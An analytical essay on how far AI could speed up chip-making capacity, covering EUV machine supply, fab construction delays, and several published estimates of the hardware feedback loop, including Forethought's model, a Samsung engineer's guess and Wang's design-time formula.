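Reports also disagree about the first deliveries. In October, Tom's Hardware cited unofficial sources who expected Terafab's first EUV machine in mid-2027. According to the December reports, at least one machine due at the end of 2026 will now arrive in early 2027. 聯合新聞網 presents this as a delay in ASML's deliveries, but 东方财富网's *Terafab进度延迟也不放缓脚步 据悉将向阿斯麦订购400亿美元设备* (2026) attributes it to Terafab's own slow progress. The cause matters because Terafab may be able to finish a late cleanroom sooner by adding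 builders, but that would not make a late machine arrive any earlier.

Terafab has also asked some Japanese suppliers to deliver within months. Its first machines may well arrive early, since a supplier can move one customer ahead of another. But as long as ASML sells all the EUV machines it can make, each one that Terafab gets early delays another chipmaker's, and the world's output of advanced chips hardly changes.

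### Which delays AI could shorten

Delays in adding capacity come from physical processes, suppliers with limited capacity, and the way people organise and approve the work. Most stages are delayed by more than one of these.

| Delay | Main cause | What AI or robots could do |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete reaching full strength, often about a month | Physics | Schedule other work around it |
| Wafers inside machines | Physics | Little, without new machines or a new process |
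| Burn-in and long reliability tests | Physics | Choose better tests, but not make parts age at their normal rate any sooner |
| EUV mirrors and other parts with one supplier | Supply chain | Help that supplier expand and waste fewer parts |
| Applications, reviews and hearings for permits | Organisation | Prepare documents and check them faster |
| Design and coordination of building work | Organisation | Find conflicts in the plans and adjust schedules |
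| Installation of pipes, cables and machines | Organisation and labour supply | Add workers, if robots become skilled enough |

The differences between countries suggest that organisation matters a lot. In the 2010s, American fabs took 276 days longer to build than Taiwanese ones, although physical steps such as concrete hardening take no longer in the United States. Larger or more advanced buildings may explain some of that gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. If an American builder using AI could match the Taiwanese average, construction would take about 30 percent less time.

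AI that works only on computers could help with parts of building a fab. It could draft a permit application in days and check thousands of drawings for pipes that run through each other. A government agency would still need to review the application, and the review might take longer if AI made it easy for opponents to submit objections. Speeding up the review procedure would require changing the law or the agency, which better software can't do by itself.

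Robots could have more effect on the 30 to 40 million hours of building work, but they would need to weld pipes, pull cables and connect machines in crowded spaces. The robots fabs use today need a technician beside them for much simpler jobs. Even with good robots, doubling their number wouldn't halve the construction time, because only so many can work in one room and some jobs can't start until others are finished.

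Supply-chain delays are only partly physical. Mirrors take time to polish and measure, but the number that Zeiss can work on at once depends on how much equipment it bought several years ago. It would have bought more if it had been sure of today's demand, so better forecasts, firm long-term orders and loans like ASML's can shorten these delays. ASML says in its annual report that it already uses AI to plan the order of its production steps and to speed up research, but it gives no figure for how many more machines this produces.

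Faster construction also helps less when machines are scarce. Suppose permits and design take 12 months, the building and cleanroom 18, installing and qualifying machines 9, and increasing output to volume production 6, or 45 months in total. AI and robots cut the first two stages to 6 and 12 months, so the cleanroom is ready in month 18 instead of month 30. If ASML can't deliver machines until month 30, the cleanroom stands idle for a year and volume production still starts in month 45. To start a year earlier, the company would have to order its machines earlier, before it knew how fast it could build, or persuade ASML to give it machines meant for another customer. For the industry as a whole, only more EUV machines, or more wafers from each one, would remove the wait.

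## Estimates of how fast AI could improve its own hardware

Published estimates of AI's effect on chip-making seem to contradict each other, in large part because forecasters measure different things, over different periods, and make different assumptions about what AI can do. One estimate implies that advanced manufacturing capacity would be about a tenth higher after three years. Another gives a two-in-three chance that chip research would keep getting faster once AI does all of it.

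### The Forethought model

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and called the result an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops that could cause one. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that go into the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing fabs make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport raw materials and build and run more fabs, so that more chips are made. The two chip loops together make up the hardware feedback loop.

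| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | About 50% | About 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into fabs and making a stock of chips, many months | About 65% | About 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building fabs, years | About 80% | About 10^5-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

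The paper describes these numbers as very rough. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and at about 90 percent for all three loops. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them accelerates would be 82.5 percent. The lower figure of 75 percent suggests that the paper treats the loops as likely to be strong or weak together.

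All these percentages are conditional on AI already doing all the work in the loop, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. The chance that chip research will start to accelerate in any particular decade is therefore much lower than 65 percent.

The 80 percent figure for chip production comes mostly from a thought experiment. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, and if the robots also improve, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The argument depends on robots that can do every job from mining ore to fitting mirrors, which is far beyond what today's fab robots can do.

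### When a loop accelerates

A loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. This can be written as

A = R^r

where R is all the research done so far and A is the performance that a dollar of chips provides, both set to 1 at the start. The exponent r is the number of times performance doubles when research doubles once.

Suppose AI does all the research and its owner spends the same amount on a new fleet of chips every year. The research done in any year is then proportional to the performance of the chips delivered at the end of the previous year. The table shows how much chips improve each year if the first year's gain is 44 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

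| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 32% | 44% | 54% |
| 3 | 25% | 44% | 68% |
| 4 | 20% | 44% | 92% |
| 5 | 17% | 44% | 136% |
| Total after 5 years | 3.4-fold | 6.2-fold | 17-fold |

With r = 1, the extra research exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. With r = 2, the loop accelerates, but slowly at first. After three years, its chips are 3.7 times as good as at the start, compared with 2.4 times for the loop that is slowing down.

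With the one-year delay, performance rises 17-fold in five years. If new chips were available as soon as they were invented, the same formula with r = 2 and the same initial rate of research would give infinite performance in that time. Economists call this a singularity, and in practice it means that the model no longer describes anything real. A forecast that leaves out the delay can therefore be right about whether a loop accelerates but predict the acceleration far too early.

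Chip and software research could together accelerate progress even if neither would alone. If doubling the research input gives 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance, each feedback loop falls short of the one doubling needed for acceleration. Together they give 1.2 doublings of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it.

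### The five historical doublings

The best evidence for a strong chip technology loop is historical. According to Forethought, each doubling of total research input into hardware has produced about five doublings (a 32-fold increase) of FLOP per dollar, the amount of arithmetic a dollar's worth of chips can do.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that such returns are usually inferred by dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research that produced it. For example, if performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years while research spending doubled every twelve and a half, r would be 5. Research can still get harder when r is high. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list computer hardware among the fields that have needed ever more research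 labour to maintain the same rate of progress.

However, the figure of five covers every kind of input, since chip companies doubled their test wafers, pilot lines and measuring machines as well as their engineers. AI software would multiply only the thinking. Forethought acknowledges that this lowers the number but still considers more than one doubling likely.

A standard formula from economics shows how much the number could fall. Suppose research input is

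R = T^s × E^(1 − s)

where T is the amount of thinking, E the amount of experimental equipment and wafers, and s the weight of thinking. If T doubles and E stays the same, R grows by a factor of 2^s, so the five doublings shrink to 5s.

| Weight of thinking, s | Doublings of FLOP per dollar when only thinking doubles |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |

Under this formula, the loop accelerates if thinking has a weight above one fifth. That threshold seems low, since engineers' judgement decides which experiments a fab runs. But the formula favours AI by assuming that thinking can replace wafers without limit. With s = 0.4, a thousand times as much thinking would have the same effect as increasing every input 16-fold, even if the fab ran no additional experiments.

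At the other extreme, if every useful idea needed its own experiment, more ideas would not help once the fab was running as many experiments as it could. Fabs are probably somewhere in between, given the twentyfold range in learning per unit that Bohn and Lapré found at one chipmaker.

The returns to a sudden doubling of research input should be lower than the historical record suggests. Past doublings took years, so engineers could use the results of one experiment to plan the next. An AI developer might double its AI workforce in months, but many of the new researchers would have to wait for the same results or would duplicate each other's work.

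Physics also limits how long chips can keep improving at the historical rate of five doublings per doubling of research input. Forethought estimates that chips can improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm and about a million-fold if they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. At the historical rate, chipmakers would achieve the 100-fold improvement, or 6.6 doublings, before research input had tripled. Further improvement would require a new kind of chip, for which the historical returns are a poor guide.

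This comparison mixes units, since the limits are measured in arithmetic per joule and the historical record in arithmetic per dollar. A chip can become cheaper without becoming more energy-efficient. When a reader pointed this out after the essay appeared, the authors agreed but still thought their total for the two chip loops was right. They had chosen energy efficiency because it gave a clean estimate.

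### Objections to the delays

The same reader questioned the delay of months for chip technology, because improvements at ASML often need new fabs. The authors accepted this as well. Their appendix already notes that a company such as Nvidia can often have a new design made without delay, whereas ASML has to build its improved machines and chipmakers have to install them before the machines can be used to make chips.

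Forethought gives two reasons why the slowest step need not limit the speed of the whole loop. The first is that AI will start by taking over the fast steps, and the resulting progress will help shorten the slow ones. The second is that in many cases the slow steps contribute only a small part of the progress. This may be true of basic materials science, which Forethought considers a minor source of progress, but not of ASML's research, which it considers a major one.

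OpenAI's Jalapeño chip also suggests a longer delay. It uses an existing TSMC process and an existing type of machine, so it should be one of the fast cases, but most of its production is expected about two years after tape-out. A large cloud company with a proven design might take about a year, which is still slow compared with the three months it takes to train a new model.

The reader's third objection was that the chip production loop might be less about automating chip factories than about using AI labour to expand the whole economy, since more chips eventually need more power stations. The authors agreed with this too and said they had explained the point badly. It makes the 80 percent figure harder to interpret, because the relevant input is then the whole industrial economy, most of which has nothing to do with chips.

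### A fab engineer's estimate

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States has made a much more cautious estimate. If AI suddenly became able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed, the engineer estimates that chip-making capacity would grow 20 to 30 percent faster over the next two or three years.

The engineer's estimate refers to an increase in the growth rate. SEMI expects capacity at advanced nodes to grow by 14 percent a year, so the engineer's range implies growth of 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year, and the extra capacity builds up slowly.

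| | 14% a year | 16.8% a year | 18.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth after 3 years | 1.48-fold | 1.59-fold | 1.65-fold |
| Gain over the baseline after 3 years | – | 8% | 11% |
| Growth after 10 years | 3.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Time to double | 5.3 years | 4.5 years | 4.1 years |

After three years the industry would have only 8 to 11 percent more capacity than without the AI, which means it would reach its three-year target about six to eight months early. The ten-year figures extend the estimate beyond the period it was meant for.

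The engineer expects AI to help most with yield, planning, construction schedules and technician training. The remaining obstacles include the supply of EUV machines, the months a wafer spends in the fab, and tests of how parts age. Capable humanoid robots would hardly change the result, because robots already run most of a modern fab apart from repairs, and a robot that put the wrong seal in a machine could cause enormous losses. New technicians can start entry-level work after eight to ten weeks of training, so the engineer doesn't regard them as a hard limit.

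The baseline comes from SEMI, but the engineer describes the 20 to 30 percent as a guess based on experience and on reading about how long fabs take to expand. That experience is relevant because the engineer works on the kind of AI in question. However, no calculation connects the list of obstacles to the range, so a reader could accept every obstacle and still choose 10 or 60 percent.

The engineer says in one place that ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a year, which is right for 2026, but in another repeats the mistaken figure of 65 a quarter. The error doesn't affect the 20 to 30 percent figure, because the engineer didn't calculate it from the number of machines.

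ASML's growth suggests that either the baseline is too low or something other than EUV machines will limit capacity. If advanced capacity grows in step with the number of EUV machines, and the 65 machines of 2026 add 14 percent, then the 85 planned for 2027 would add 16 percent and the roughly 107 under study for 2028 would add 17 or 18 percent. Ordinary investment could therefore raise growth by about as much as the engineer expects from a dramatic advance in AI.

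Capacity also leaves out yield. If a new process yields 70 percent and AI raises that to 85 percent, the fab produces 21 percent more working chips from the same number of wafers. That is about twice the gain in the table, but a fab can make this gain only once per process and would probably reach a similar yield later without AI. The engineer lists yield among the areas where AI would help most, so counting working chips instead of wafers might show a larger benefit.

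### How much sooner one chip could be finished

Wang considers the time needed to design and make a single chip. His formula divides a project into stages that follow one another:

new time / old time = h + w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …

Here w is a stage's share of the original time, s is how many times faster that stage becomes, and h is the extra time spent managing the AI's work and the evidence that the work is correct. The table gives his central scenario for 2027 to 2031, in which the process ends when the chip has been manufactured and qualified.

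| Stage | Share of old time | Speed-up | Time left, as share of old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15% | 4 times | 3.8% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 times | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 times | 16.0% |
| Fabrication, assembly and production test | 20% | 1.03 times | 19.4% |
| Testing and qualifying the finished design | 10% | 1.2 times | 8.3% |
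| Extra management | – | – | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | – | 68.0% |

The project takes 68 percent of its former time, so it is 1.47 times as fast. Wang's conservative scenario gives a speed-up of 1.16 times, and his most optimistic one gives 2 times. If specification, RTL and verification took no time and the other rows stayed the same, the project would take 46.8 percent of its former time, a speed-up of about 2.1 times. Without the improvement in the later stages, that speed-up would be 1.9 times.

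Wang chose the hypothetical shares and speed-ups in the table to show how the formula behaves, and says they are neither industry averages nor forecasts. The calculation is useful mainly for checking vendors' claims that design has become 10 or 50 times faster. Even if such a claim were correct for one early stage, the whole project would be less than twice as fast.

Jalapeño's dates offer a check on these estimates and show that the choice of endpoint matters as much as the speed-ups. Removing the 16 months before tape-out would have left only the six months of manufacturing, so the first chips would have arrived 3.7 times faster. The bulk of production, in late 2027, would arrive only 1.6 times faster.

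The formula also assumes that each stage ends before the next begins. If verification already runs alongside design, speeding up design may save little. Faster fabrication could matter more than the 1.03 in the table suggests. If hot lots, which get priority in the fab, doubled the speed of everything in the fabrication row, the total speedup would rise from 1.47 to 1.71 times. Test chips would benefit from this far more than volume production would.

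The stage-by-stage formula leaves out respins, and Wang thinks avoiding them may save more time than any of the speed-ups. To account for them, he multiplies the probability of each respin by the delay it causes and adds the result to the expected time. If 86 percent of projects need a respin, as the 2024 industry survey suggests, and each respin causes a seven-month delay, cutting the share to 50 percent would save an average of two and a half months per project. AI that checked designs more thoroughly could therefore bring chips to market sooner even if it made verification slightly slower.

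A shorter project also doesn't guarantee faster progress. Suppose a new generation arrives every 24 months and doubles performance per dollar, or 41 percent growth a year. If Wang's central scenario cut the interval to about 16 months and each generation still doubled performance, growth would be 66 percent a year. But part of each improvement comes from better manufacturing processes and memory, which don't arrive sooner just because designers work faster.

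### Forecasts that start from software

Chan and colleagues, whose 22 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, leave hardware out of their main argument because it depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years, whereas improved software can be used in research almost at once. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If such values lasted after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

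That is less time than an average fab takes to build. A software-driven explosion of this kind would have to run on existing chips, or on chips that fabs could make with the machines they had, so the speed of the hardware feedback loop would hardly affect its start.

Hardware becomes important again if software research needs more and more computing power. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers don't yet know whether they do. Small experiments may be enough to predict what will work at full scale. If they aren't, AI progress could go only as fast as chipmakers could supply the computing power to test new ideas.

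*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in other sectors as well as software. In the model, progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher economic output funds more research. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the research in other sectors. Tasks that resist automation do not change this outcome as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

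The most striking part of this result is the 5 percent share, which means that chip research would need little automation of its own. But software produces most of the effect in the simulation. At VerWey's world average of 682 days per fab, six years is enough for only about three rounds of construction if each round has to wait for the one before. More money would let companies build more fabs in each round but would not make the rounds much shorter.

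*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves separate sectors for software, hardware and data to future work. Economists are therefore at an early stage in modelling how the software and hardware loops affect each other.

### A forecast that starts from machines

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that the United States will add roughly 20 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026. He expects ASML to become the main limit on AI computing by 2030, ahead of electricity.

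*Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a written summary of the interview, gives the numbers behind this view. Making one gigawatt of AI chips a year takes about 3.5 EUV machines, and ASML's output was expected to rise from about 70 machines a year to about 100 by 2030. If every new machine made AI chips, each year's deliveries would add 20 gigawatts to the industry's annual output at first and 29 gigawatts in 2030.

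By July 2026, ASML was studying an increase that would take its output past 100 machines a year in 2028, two years earlier than Patel forecast. Demand from AI companies led to this change within four months. ASML still has to carry out the plan, but forecasts that treat its output as fixed look too pessimistic, even if AI contributes nothing to the engineering.

For a few years, a single AI developer's computing power can multiply while the world's advanced chipmaking capacity grows by 14 or 18 percent a year. Patel thought that Anthropic, which had roughly 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in March, could reach five or six by the end of the year, partly by renting capacity that other customers had given up or never bought. Better software also lets the same chips do more. According to Patel, an Nvidia H100 chip produces more text with GPT-5.4 than with the older and weaker GPT-4.

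### Which disagreements are real

The estimates differ in what they assume and what they measure.

| Estimate | What AI does | What is measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, chip technology | All chip research and design | Whether progress accelerates by itself | About 65% likely |
| Forethought, chip production | All physical work as well | Whether growth accelerates by itself | About 80% likely |
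| Samsung engineer | All digital office work, at ten times human speed | Wafer capacity after 3 years | 8–11% higher |
| Wang, central scenario | Speeds up each stage by an assumed amount | Time to one qualified chip | 1.47 times faster |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of other research | Time until modelled growth becomes infinite | Within 6 years |
| Patel | No specific contribution | Main limit on computing power by 2030 | EUV machines |

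Most of these results could be true together. The Samsung engineer's 18 percent a year would fit the early years of Forethought's gradual scenario, in which growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. A loop can tend strongly to accelerate and still add little in three years, as the earlier table shows for r = 2.

Some of the apparent conflict arises because Wang's estimate concerns better chips and the engineer's concerns more chips. If Wang's central scenario raised the growth of performance per dollar from 41 to 66 percent a year, chips after three years would deliver 63 percent more performance per dollar than they otherwise would. The engineer's estimate adds 8 to 11 percent more wafers. Multiplying the two effects gives 75 to 82 percent more computing power from that year's production, nearly all of it from better chips. This is close to an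 upper limit under those assumptions, because it assumes that each generation still doubles performance and that the shorter schedule applies from the first day.

The disagreement about robots is harder to resolve. The engineer considers robots that replace technicians in fabs that already run well, where there is little left to gain. Forethought considers robots that build more robots, machines and fabs, which could expand production for as long as materials and energy allowed. The engineer's argument has little bearing on the second possibility, but it does show that robots able to work in a fab would not be enough to start the production loop. They would also have to work at ASML, Zeiss and the thousands of other suppliers behind each machine.

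The forecasters also disagree about whether today's delays will last. The engineer treats the time needed for concrete, burn-in and fab processing as nearly fixed, whereas Forethought expects AI to find ways around these delays. Differences in construction times between countries and ASML's expansion plans suggest that some delays shrink when people organise the work differently or pay for more capacity. Nobody has shown that AI can shorten wafer processing. In the earlier example with r = 2, cutting the delay from a year to six months raises the gain in chip performance only from 3.7-fold to 4.5-fold after three years, but from 17-fold to about 38-fold after five.
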